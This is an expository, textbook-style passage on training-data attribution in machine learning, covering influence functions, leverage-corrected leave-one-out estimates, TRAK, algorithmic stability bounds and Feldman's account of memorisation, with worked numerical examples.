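A training example that the model classifies with near certainty has $\bar\pi\approx0$, so removing it changes almost nothing. Examples the model gets wrong have the most influence.

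Koh and Liang tested the formula without some of these factors, using a model that separates handwritten ones from sevens. Without $\bar\pi$, many training images scored high when they should have scored close to zero. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a seven appeared to help with a test seven and every image of a one appeared to harm it, because pixel values are never negative and so neither are the inner products $x_{\text{test}}^\top x$. With the full formula, many sevens turned out to harm the prediction, which a search for the most similar training images would have missed.

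The amount of computation depends on the order of multiplication. Forming and inverting $H$ takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, which is too many for a model with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang instead solve the linear system $Hs=\nabla\phi$ once for each query. They use the conjugate gradient method, which requires only products of $H$ with vectors, so $H$ itself is never formed. For a single example, such a product takes about as much computation as a gradient. The score of each training example is then the inner product of $s$ with that example's gradient, divided by $n$. Sun and Valaee point out that solving the system exactly for a large model can still take more computation than retraining it.

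### Conditions

The derivation assumes that the loss has two continuous derivatives in $\theta$ near $\hat\theta$, that the gradient at $\hat\theta$ is zero, and that $H$ is invertible. The implicit function theorem then guarantees a single smooth path of stationary points of the reweighted objective through $\hat\theta$ as $\varepsilon$ varies near zero.

If the Hessian $H$ has no inverse, the objective is flat, to second order, in some direction. In unregularised least squares with more parameters than examples, for instance, the parameters can move along such a direction without changing any training prediction, so there is no single minimum whose movement can be tracked. Weight decay of strength $\gamma$ adds $2\gamma$ to every eigenvalue of $H$, which makes $H$ invertible for any convex loss.

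Smoothness and an invertible Hessian are only local conditions, though, so if the objective has several minima, the retrained model may end up in a different one. Strict convexity rules this out because it allows at most one minimum. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, add bounds on the gradients and third derivatives, which limit how fast the true path can bend away from its tangent. They also explain that deep networks violate the assumption that the minimum moves smoothly.

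### The three points again

The line through the origin fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) meets every condition. The loss is quadratic, the minimum is unique, and $H=28/3$. The residual at (3, 6) is 1.071, so the gradient there is $-2\times3\times1.071=-6.43$, and removing the point changes the slope by an estimated $\tfrac13\times(-6.43)/9.33=-0.230$.

| Point removed | Estimated change in slope | Exact change | Estimate ÷ exact |
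|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.046 | +0.049 | 0.93 |
| (2, 2) | +0.184 | +0.257 | 0.71 |
| (3, 6) | −0.230 | −0.643 | 0.36 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but the one for the most influential point is barely a third of the true change. Without a penalty, the three gradients add up to zero at the minimum, so the estimates do too. The exact changes add up to −0.336.

We can see the reason by giving (3, 6) an arbitrary weight $w$ and solving for the slope:

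$$\hat\theta(w)=\frac{5+18w}{5+9w}.$$

At $w=1$ this curve has slope 0.230, and the influence function uses that slope all the way down to $w=0$. But the denominator, which is proportional to the objective's curvature, shrinks from 14 to 5 as $w$ falls from 1 to 0, so the curve is nearly eight times as steep at $w=0$ as at $w=1$. Halving the weight lowers the fitted slope by 0.169, and removing the other half lowers it by another 0.474.

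This loss of curvature corresponds to the term $\varepsilon\,\nabla^2\ell$, which dropped out of the derivation at $\varepsilon=0$. The exact formula accounts for it with the factor $1/(1-h_i)$. The point (3, 6) has leverage 9/14, so the estimated change from removing it is only 5/14 of the exact change.

If the measurement $\phi$ is not linear in $\theta$, the estimate has a second source of error. Suppose the true label at $x=4$ is 8. Removing (3, 6) raises the squared error there from 2.04 to 16, an increase of 13.96, while the influence function predicts 2.62. Even the exact change in slope, multiplied by the gradient of the squared error, gives only 7.35. Evaluating $\phi$ at the estimated new parameters avoids this second error and usually takes very little computation.

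### Dividing by one minus the leverage

Dividing each estimate in the table by its $1-h_i$ gives the exact changes. This correction generalises to a single step of Newton's method from $\hat\theta$. The step approximates the remaining examples' loss by a quadratic, using the Hessian of those examples alone, and moves to the quadratic's minimum. For a quadratic loss, this gives exactly the retrained parameters.

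A different Hessian for every removal sounds expensive. When the prediction is a function of $\theta^\top x$, however, a single example contributes only a multiple of $x_ix_i^\top$ to the Hessian, and the Sherman–Morrison identity reduces the new inverse to a rescaling:

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx\frac{1}{1-h_i}\cdot\frac1nH^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta),\qquad h_i=\frac{\ell_i''}{n}\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

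Here $\ell_i''$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta^\top x_i$. It is 2 for squared loss, which gives the usual leverage. For logistic regression it is $\bar\pi_i(1-\bar\pi_i)$, so an example with an unusual input still has low leverage if its predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. The formula is no longer exact for logistic regression because the curvature changes between the old minimum and the new one.

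Statisticians call this approximate leave-one-out and use it mainly for cross-validation, which estimates a model's error on new data. The usual method splits the data into five or ten parts and holds out each in turn, so every fit uses fewer examples than the final one. Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the extra-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*, simulated a regression with 1,000 parameters and 250 examples and found that this biases the error estimate badly unless the number of parts is large. Leaving out one example at a time had the least bias, and their approximation to it requires only one fit.

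*Rescaled Influence Functions* tests the correction on logistic regressions fitted to features of images, emails and sounds. The experiments removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, refitted the model, and compared the actual changes in test predictions and losses with the estimates, which were sums of the removed examples' individual scores. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the changes, while the rescaled scores followed them closely. On a dataset of dog and fish images with more features (2,048) than images (1,800), the ordinary estimate became accurate only under strong weight decay, when the penalty supplies most of the curvature and removing examples hardly changes it. The underestimate also matters for security, because a search for suspicious examples could miss a planted one. When the experimenters added a mislabelled image to the training set, the ordinary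 estimate tended to understate how much removing it would change the prediction.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives the size of both errors for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, assuming that $p$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Removing one example moves the parameters a distance of order $\sqrt p/n$. Up to logarithmic factors, the average error is of order $p^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function and $p/n^2$ for the Newton step. Relative to the distance moved, the errors are therefore about $p/n$, which is the average leverage, and $\sqrt p/n$. With 100 parameters the Newton step is about ten times as accurate, though both are accurate when $n$ is large.

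Earlier proofs required the objective to curve strongly everywhere, but the logistic loss curves only weakly far from its minimum. Rubinstein and Hopkins require strong curvature only near the Newton step.

### Origins in robust statistics

All of this is older than machine learning's interest in it. The jackknife, a method for estimating how uncertain a statistic is, recomputes the statistic with each observation left out. In a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, proposed lowering an observation's weight very slightly instead and taking the limit. For a one-parameter estimate that solves $\sum_iw_i\,g(X_i,\theta)=0$, he obtained the derivative

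$$-\frac{g(X_k,\hat\theta)}{\frac1n\sum_i g'(X_i,\hat\theta)}.$$

When $g$ is the derivative of a loss, this is the one-dimensional case of $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell$. Jaeckel squared these derivatives and summed them to estimate a variance, not to explain any prediction.

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of a whole probability distribution and studied that function's first derivative. He was concerned with robustness, meaning how far a little bad data can move an estimate. For example, the mean has an unbounded influence curve because one sufficiently extreme observation can shift it any distance.

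Regression diagnostics applied the same calculation to individual data points. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) based the distance now named after him on the exact least-squares formula. One of his examples relates US employment in each year from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The year 1956 has the largest residual relative to its standard error, and 1962 has the highest leverage, but by Cook's distance, removing 1951 moves the fit furthest. Cook remarks that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

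*Jackknifing in Unbalanced Situations* (1977) connects the exact change to the derivative. In least squares, the exact change multiplied by $1-h_i$ is proportional to the estimated influence function. The leverage correction is therefore about as old as Cook's distance. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg warned that a fitted model may reflect the odd features of a few cases more than the overall relationship. Koh and Liang cite Cook and Weisberg's textbook *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) for the general formula.

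Cook (1986) objected that the influence curve from robustness theory depends on a functional of the true distribution, and suggested that it might hinder diagnostics more than help them. The derivation from example weights describes one fitted model and one dataset, so it does not require a true distribution.

### What Koh and Liang tested

The early work used small datasets, in one case 24 observations for a model with 10 parameters. In 2017, Koh and Liang made the calculation practical for much larger models and compared its results with those of actual retraining.

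The first comparison used logistic regression on all ten handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. For one misclassified test image, the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence were removed one at a time, and the model was refitted after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. This was a favourable case because the loss was convex and there were about seven training images per parameter.

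They then trained a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the images. After 500,000 steps it had not reached a minimum, and its Hessian had directions of negative curvature, so they damped the Hessian by adding 0.01 to every eigenvalue. Over the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. They retrained for 30,000 steps from the parameters already found, so the experiment tested how the existing solution adjusts, which is easier to predict than the outcome of a fresh run.

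Support vector machines violate the smoothness condition because the hinge loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a kink. Its second derivative does not show how close an example is to the kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects. Koh and Liang kept the fitted model but computed influence with a slightly rounded hinge. The estimates then had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining, and 0.91 with a hinge a hundred times more rounded.

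Several case studies applied the scores to practical problems. In the clearest one, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from a training set of about 20,000 patients, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction for one of those test children as the next most influential patient. The fitted coefficients would not have revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a child.

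In another study, Koh and Liang looked for wrong labels without using test data. They flipped the labels of 10% of a spam filter's 4,147 training emails and ranked the emails by self-influence, which is the effect of removing an example on the model's loss on that example. For squared loss the estimate is $2h_ie_i^2$, which is never negative, because $H$ is positive definite, and is large only if the example has a large residual and some leverage. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

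The formula also has a version for small changes to a training input. Koh and Liang used it to flip the prediction on 57% of 591 correctly classified test images, each time by making a change too small to see to one of the 1,800 training images. They retrained only the last layer of the network, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features.

### TRAK

For a whole neural network, the minimum may not be unique and the Hessian is enormous. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) therefore approximates the network with a logistic regression, for which the leave-one-out formula works well.

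The first step is to linearise. For a classifier that gives the correct label probability $\pi$, define the output $f=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. The usual loss $-\log\pi$ then equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of logistic regression, so everything complicated about the network lies in how $f$ depends on $\theta$. TRAK replaces that dependence with a straight line through the trained parameters:

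$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\hat\theta)+g(z)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta),\qquad g(z)=\nabla_\theta f(z;\hat\theta).$$

The result is a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients $g(z_i)$ in place of the images or sentences.

These inputs have $p$ entries, one for each network parameter. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix with $k$ columns, where $k$ is much smaller than $p$, to get a short vector $\psi_i$. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection approximately preserves inner products with high probability, up to a common scale.

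The third step applies approximate leave-one-out to the short vectors. With $\Psi$ the matrix whose rows are the $\psi_i$, and $R$ the diagonal matrix of the terms $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, example $i$ gets the score

$$\frac{\psi(z)^\top(\Psi^\top R\,\Psi)^{-1}\psi_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-\pi_i).$$

This estimates the output before removal minus the output after it, so its sign is opposite to that of the leave-one-out effect. In practice, Park and colleagues drop both $R$ and the denominator because they found that these make little difference. The program therefore omits the leverage correction that appears in the derivation, and computes an influence function with a simplified Hessian.

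TRAK reduces noise in two further steps. It averages over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, because two runs on the same data can give different models. It then shrinks all the scores towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter for any one query.

To test the scores, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each, and recorded the average output on a query. Summing the attribution scores over the examples in a half gives a predicted output, and the LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the halves. On image classifiers and a small language model, TRAK did about as well as datamodels, which fit the scores directly to the results of thousands of training runs, with less than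 a hundredth of the computation on average. However, a rank correlation doesn't change if every score is too small by the same factor, so a high LDS does not show that the predicted effects have the right size.

### Which influences survive the approximations

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, traced the error through the three main steps. They assume that the data come from a model of the same kind as the fitted one, with true parameters $\theta^*$, and compare two extreme cases, one where the query is the training example itself and one where it is independent of the whole training set. The table gives orders of magnitude for both cases, omitting logarithmic and similarly small factors. For the independent query, the first three entries are upper bounds.

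| Quantity | Query is the training example | Query is independent |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removal | $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/n$ | $\lVert\theta^*\rVert/n$ |
| Error from linearising | $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/n$ | $\lVert\theta^*\rVert/n$ |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2/n^{3/2}$ | $\lVert\theta^*\rVert/n^{3/2}$ |
| Shrinkage from projecting to $k$ dimensions | $k/p$ | $\sqrt{k/p}$ |

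If each of the $p$ parameters is of order 1, then $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ is of order $p$, and an example's effect on its own prediction is of order $p/n$, which is again the average leverage. This effect is a sum of $p$ contributions of the same sign. For an unrelated query, the contributions have mixed signs and largely cancel, so the effect is of order $\sqrt p/n$.

The leave-one-out formula adds little error, smaller than the effect by a factor of $\sqrt n$. Linearising $f$ adds an error that can be as large as the effect. The linearised objective has the same minimum but omits the curvature of $f$, so its Hessian is wrong and the minimum moves by the wrong amount when an example is removed. Two examples whose true effects differ by a factor of, say, 1.5 can therefore easily swap places in the ranking. A gap of order $\lVert\theta^*\rVert$ is much harder to close, because both the effects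 and the errors are small for unrelated queries.

In their simulation of a three-class problem with 200 parameters, linearising inflated typical strong effects by 60 to 80%, but it inflated the larger effects among unrelated pairs about as much. Before any approximation, the 5th-percentile effect among related pairs was 1.66 times the 95th-percentile effect among unrelated pairs. After the linearising and leave-one-out steps, the ratio was still 1.49.

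Projection then narrows the gap, because it shrinks the related scores faster than the unrelated ones. The same ratio was 1.42 with 150 dimensions, 1.11 with 100, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20. With 50 or 20 dimensions, many unrelated examples outscored related ones. Tong and colleagues conclude that $k$ must be much larger than $p/\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ to keep the two groups apart. They report a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Queries that resemble a training example but are not identical to it fall between the two extremes, and the effect grows in proportion to the correlation.

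Li and colleagues studied the reliability of rankings by testing which pairs of TRAK scores provably keep their order under small changes to the data distribution. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could certify no pairs using ordinary distances between feature vectors, but 68.7% using distances rescaled to the spread of the features. The zero reflects a very loose bound and is not evidence that the rankings change, but even the better method leaves almost a third of the pairs without a guarantee.

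The main theorems of Tong and colleagues hold only for models with fewer parameters than training examples. For models with more parameters than examples, they offer a preliminary analysis with a ridge penalty. An image network with 11 million parameters trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 is far outside the range of the proofs, so the evidence that strong influences still stand out in such a network comes from experiments.

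## Why a predictor that generalises depends little on most single examples

A model generalises when its loss on new examples is close to its loss on the training set. The generalisation gap is population risk minus empirical risk. Its expected value equals the average rise in loss on a training example when the model is retrained with a fresh example in its place, so a model with a small gap can't depend much on most single examples for its fit.

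### Algorithmic stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, ask how much the output of a training procedure changes when its dataset changes slightly. A procedure has uniform stability $\beta$ if, for every training set of $n$ examples, every $i$ and every possible example $z$,

$$|\ell(z;\hat\theta)-\ell(z;\hat\theta_{-i})|\le\beta .$$

So $\beta$ limits every leave-one-out effect on every loss at once. They call a procedure stable if $\beta$ falls in proportion to $1/n$.

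Stability depends on how the procedure searches the model class, whereas the VC-dimension depends only on the size of the class. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a vote among the $k$ closest training examples. Its VC-dimension is infinite, so Vapnik's bound is useless for it. But removing one of the $n$ training examples can change the label of a new input only if that example is among the $k$ closest, which has probability $k/n$. With $k=5$ and $n=10{,}000$, the probability is one in 2,000.

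This is an average over inputs. The worst case is much larger, because removing an example can flip the predicted label at nearby inputs where the vote was close. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label, uniform stability can only be 0 or 1, and 0 means that the procedure returns the same classifier whatever the data. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore also use a weaker condition, hypothesis stability, which averages the change in loss over training sets and test examples.

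### How far one example can move the minimum

Let $F$ be the training objective, including any weight decay, and let $F_{-i}$ be the same objective without example $i$'s term, so that $F(\theta)=F_{-i}(\theta)+\frac1n\ell(z_i;\theta)$. Suppose that $F_{-i}$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in every direction. Then, for any parameters $a$ and $b$,

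$$\big(\nabla F_{-i}(a)-\nabla F_{-i}(b)\big)^\top(a-b)\ge\lambda\lVert a-b\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose also that the gradient of each example's loss is never longer than $L$. (Here $L$ is a fixed number, not the empirical risk $L(\theta)$, and $\lambda$ is a curvature, not the ridge penalty.)

Now take $a=\hat\theta$ and $b=\hat\theta_{-i}$. The gradient of $F_{-i}$ is zero at $\hat\theta_{-i}$. At $\hat\theta$ the gradient of the full objective is zero, so $\nabla F_{-i}(\hat\theta)=-\frac1n\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$. Therefore

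$$\lambda\lVert\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i}\rVert^2\le-\frac1n\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)^\top(\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i})\le\frac Ln\lVert\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i}\rVert,$$

and dividing by the distance gives

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i}\rVert\le\frac{L}{\lambda n}.$$

Each loss changes by at most $L$ times this distance, so $\beta\le L^2/(\lambda n)$. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the corresponding bound for kernel methods with weight decay, including support vector machines, whose loss is not differentiable everywhere.

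In logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, we can take $L=1$. Weight decay of strength $\gamma=0.005$ guarantees $\lambda=2\gamma=0.01$. With 1,000 training examples, removing any one moves the parameters by at most 0.1 and changes the loss on any example by at most 0.1. With a million examples, both limits are 0.0001. For comparison, a model that gives each label a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

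The proof uses the gradient of example $i$ only at $\hat\theta$, so we can replace $L$ with that gradient's actual length. For the three points from before, the gradient of the loss on (3, 6) has length 6.43, and the curvature of the objective without that point is 10/3. The bound is $6.43/(3\times10/3)=0.643$, which is exactly how far the slope moves when we remove the point.

If weight decay supplies all the curvature and we reduce $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/n$ as the dataset grows, the bound doesn't shrink. Plain empirical risk minimisation can still be stable when the data supply the curvature. For example, the mean of $n$ labels between 0 and $B$ is a plain empirical risk minimiser, and removing a label moves it by at most $B/n$. Bousquet and Elisseeff's conclusion that a stable procedure has to depart considerably from plain empirical risk minimisation is therefore too strong as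 a general rule, but it does fit linear models with more parameters than examples, where the unpenalised objective is flat in some directions.

### The replace-one identity

Stability limits the gap because of an exact identity. Draw a fresh example $z_i'$ from $P$, put it in the place of $z_i$, and train again with the same recipe. If $\hat\theta^{(i)}$ denotes the result, then

$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat\theta)-L(\hat\theta)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(z_i;\hat\theta^{(i)})-\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)\big].$$

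The left side is the expected generalisation gap. The right side is the average rise in loss on a training example when we swap it for a fresh one.

To prove this, we use the fact that $\hat\theta^{(i)}$ was trained without $z_i$, so its expected loss on $z_i$ equals its expected population risk. The original and swapped datasets have the same distribution, so this is also the expected population risk of $\hat\theta$. The losses $\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$ average to $L(\hat\theta)$ by definition, and subtracting gives the identity. The argument requires independent examples from one distribution, but it does not require convexity or that $\hat\theta$ minimise the empirical risk. If training is random, the expectation is also taken over its random choices.

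Self-influence, as defined earlier, removes the example instead of replacing it, which makes little difference. Average self-influence equals the gap plus the expected improvement in population risk from having $n$ examples instead of $n-1$. For example, if the predictor is the mean of $n$ labels with variance $\sigma^2$, under squared loss, the expected population risk is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$ and the expected training loss is $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$, so the gap is $2\sigma^2/n$. With 100 labels of variance 1, replacing a label raises the loss on the original label by 0.02 on average, and removing it raises that loss by 0.0201 on average.

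An average can hide large effects of opposite signs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the average can even be negative for some algorithms. For an exact minimiser, though, no self-influence by removal is negative. Since $\hat\theta_{-i}$ minimises $F_{-i}$ and $\hat\theta$ minimises $F$, we have

$$F_{-i}(\hat\theta_{-i})\le F_{-i}(\hat\theta),\qquad F(\hat\theta)\le F(\hat\theta_{-i}),$$

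and adding the two leaves $\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)\le\ell(z_i;\hat\theta_{-i})$. With no negative values to cancel the positive ones, a small average means that most values are small. If the average is 0.02, at most a tenth of the examples can have a self-influence above 0.2.

The identity concerns an example's effect on its own loss, but this also limits its effect on other queries. Write $g_i$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ for the loss gradients of the training example and a test example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the influence-function estimate satisfies

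$$\Big|\frac1n g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_i\Big|\le\sqrt{\frac1n g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i}\;\sqrt{\frac1n g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}}\,.$$

The first factor on the right is the square root of the training example's estimated self-influence. When it is small, the example can strongly affect only queries with a large second factor. The effect on unrelated queries is usually far below this limit, consistent with the orders of magnitude Tong and colleagues derived.

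All of this concerns expectations, and a guarantee for one particular training set is harder to get. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

$$2\beta+(4n\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For the logistic regression with a million examples, the expected gap is at most $2\beta=0.0002$, while this formula allows about 0.5 at 95% confidence.

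### True labels and random labels

The identity helps interpret an experiment from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image network with 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both networks reproduced all their training labels. On test images, the network trained on true labels was right 85.75% of the time and the one trained on random labels 9.78%, about chance for ten classes.

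If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the gaps are about 14 and 90 percentage points, and by the identity the average self-influences are the same. With true labels, the network would still have labelled about 86% of its training images correctly if each in turn had been replaced by another image during training. The other 14% is not negligible, so this network did depend on some individual images. With random labels, the other examples carry no information about an image's label, so a network that reproduces the label must have learned it from that example.

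Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. Because training error was always zero, average self-influence equalled test error at each share of random labels, up to sampling noise.

The experiment also shows why uniform stability can't explain the success on true labels. The definition of uniform stability covers all datasets, including those with random labels, so $\beta$ for this training procedure has to be large enough to allow a gap of 90 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a weaker notion is necessary, and they note that the weakest one is equivalent to the gap. Uniform stability is also usually intractable to compute for deep networks, according to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026).

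A small generalisation gap does not by itself show that a model is good. A model that ignores its training data has an expected gap of zero and no influential examples, however poor its predictions are.

### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

The bound $L/(\lambda n)$ applies to exact minimisers, but training usually stops before a network reaches a minimum. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved stability for the training process itself. They consider stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using one randomly chosen example at a time. They compare two runs that have the same starting point and random choices but use datasets that differ in a single example.

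At each step, the runs pick the differing example with probability $1/n$. On all other steps they apply the same update. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is not too large, such an update can't push the two runs further apart. A step on the differing example adds at most $2\alpha_tL$ to the distance, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size. After $T$ steps, the expected change in any loss is therefore at most

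$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t .$$

With $L=1$, 50,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. Under strong convexity, the bound never exceeds $2L^2/(\lambda n)$, however long training lasts. This is twice the bound for removal, as expected, because replacing an example means removing one and adding another.

Neural networks have non-convex objectives, so even identical updates can move the runs further apart. Hardt and colleagues rely on the fact that the runs coincide until they first use the differing example. The chance that this happens within the first $m$ steps is at most $m/n$. If the step sizes also shrink at least as fast as $1/t$, the runs cannot separate as far afterwards. The resulting bound vanishes as $n$ grows, provided the number of steps grows only slightly faster than $n$. Zhang and colleagues, who include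 Hardt and Recht, later called this analysis rather pessimistic because it allows only a few passes through the data.

### Networks that learn features

Much of the theory of wide networks treats their internal features as fixed at their initial values, which makes the network a kernel method. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, extend the self-influence identity to networks whose features change during training. They assume gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, and follow the network's outputs instead of its parameters. For a training set $S$, the final output on example $i$ is

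$$u_i(T)=u_i(0)-G_{i,S}\,g_S .$$

Here $g_S$ lists the initial gradients of the training loss with respect to the outputs on $S$, and the matrix $G_{i,S}$ sums their effect on the output on $z_i$ over the whole run.

Let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set after a fresh example replaces $z_i$. Training on it shifts the output on $z_i$ by

$$G_{i,S}\,(g_S-g_{S^{(i)}})+(G_{i,S}-G_{i,S^{(i)}})\,g_{S^{(i)}} .$$

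The first term is the direct effect of changing one example's initial error. The second arises because the swap changes the course of training and therefore the effect of all the other examples. For squared loss with fixed features, the second term is zero if only the label changes. Converting each shift into a change in loss and averaging over $i$ gives the expected gap exactly.

This formula assumes that the outputs are twice differentiable in the parameters, which is not strictly true of networks with ReLU units, because the ReLU function has a kink. It also assumes that the training loss is convex and twice differentiable in the outputs, that the examples are drawn independently, and that both runs start from the same parameters. It does not require the objective to be convex in the parameters or training to reach a minimum.

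Evaluating the formula would still require a new training run for every example. Litman and Guo therefore also differentiate each example's loss with respect to its own weight along a single run, and average the results. They call this estimate of the gap unbiased, but their expansion has a remainder that depends on how the derivative changes as the weight falls from 1 to 0. For the point (3, 6), the derivative accounted for only 36% of the change in slope, so the remainder can matter most for the examples with the largest effects.

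A single training step shows why shared patterns leave little self-influence. Take a batch of $b$ examples whose gradients have mean $\bar g$ and average squared distance $v$ from that mean. A step of size $\eta$ against $\bar g$ lowers the average loss on the batch by about $\eta\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. Suppose we instead evaluate each example after a step that uses only the other $b-1$. The average decrease is then about

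$$\eta\Big(\lVert\bar g\rVert^2-\frac{v}{b-1}\Big).$$

When the gradients agree, $v$ is small, and a step computed from the other examples lowers each example's loss almost as much as a step that includes it. When the gradients are pure noise around zero, the batch loss still falls, but the second expression averages zero. All the improvement then comes from each example's gradient lowering that example's own loss.

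Litman and Guo turned this comparison into a training rule that suppresses updates to parameters whose mean gradient is small relative to this noise. With the rule, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 steps with the standard optimiser AdamW. They also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on preference pairs, 30% of which had the preferred and rejected answers swapped, and the rule raised its final accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%. Both experiments are small, but they suggest that limiting self-influence during training can improve generalisation.

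Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, bound the average effect of changing one label in terms of the trained network's features. They keep the inputs fixed, replace one noisy label at a time, and consider local minima of squared loss with weight decay. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change in the prediction at the relabelled input is at most $4\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[d]/n$. The effective dimension $d$ is roughly the number of directions in which the fitted predictions can respond to the labels. In linear regression without a penalty, $d$ equals the number of parameters $p$, so the bound is $4\sigma^2$ times the average leverage. In a network, $d$ can be much smaller than the number of parameters. The result assumes that the predictions at the selected minimum vary regularly with the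 labels, which fails if changing one label makes training jump to a minimum with different predictions.

### Small effects and the data as a whole

Leave-one-out effects near zero are normal for a model that has learned a general pattern, because many examples support the pattern and the others make up for the loss of any one. A large effect suggests that the model learned something from that example that it could not learn from the rest of the data, such as a wrong label or an unusual case.

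Small single effects do not show that the data as a whole were unimportant. In the logistic regression with a million examples, removing any one moves the parameters by at most 0.0001. But with no examples at all, weight decay would set every parameter to zero, so the whole fit comes from the data. The balance of pulls makes this precise:

$$\hat\theta=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{-\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)}{\lambda n}.$$

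Each term has length at most $L/(\lambda n)$, which is again 0.0001. If the fitted parameter vector has length 5, at least 50,000 examples must have contributed to it.

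## What happens when examples are removed: memorisation and dilution

Removing one example from a neural network's training set often changes the network's answer on that example, but it seldom has much effect on the network's answer to any particular new input. Researchers have measured both effects by training thousands of networks on different subsets of the same dataset.

### Why rare examples need memorising

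When a network reproduces a training label, the label may come from that one example or follow from the others. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, separates the two cases with a leave-one-out comparison. If $h$ is the classifier trained on all the data and $h_{-i}$ the one trained without example $i$, the memorisation value of the example is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[h_{-i}(x_i)=y_i],$$

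where the probabilities cover the random choices in training. This is self-influence with accuracy in place of loss. It is 0 for a label that the network gets right either way, and 1 for a label that it gets right only after training on the example. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised if the value exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

Networks that generalise well still memorise many labels, even though textbooks treat memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. Feldman attributes this to the long tail of real data. Photographs of birds, for example, fall into many subpopulations by species, viewpoint and background. A few are common, but many are so rare that the training set contains only one example of each. Memorising that example's label improves predictions on later examples of the same kind if the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, but has almost no benefit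 if it is far rarer. A single example isn't enough to determine how rare its subpopulation is, so the most accurate policy is to memorise every such label.

Feldman proves a version of this for a simplified problem in which each subpopulation is a single point. If $U$ is the number of points that appear once in the training set and that the trained classifier still gets wrong, then

$$\text{expected error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\,\mathbb E[U],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

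Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a point, and the averages in $\tau_1$ are over the possible values of $\alpha$. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance that a point appears exactly once, so $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a point that has appeared once.

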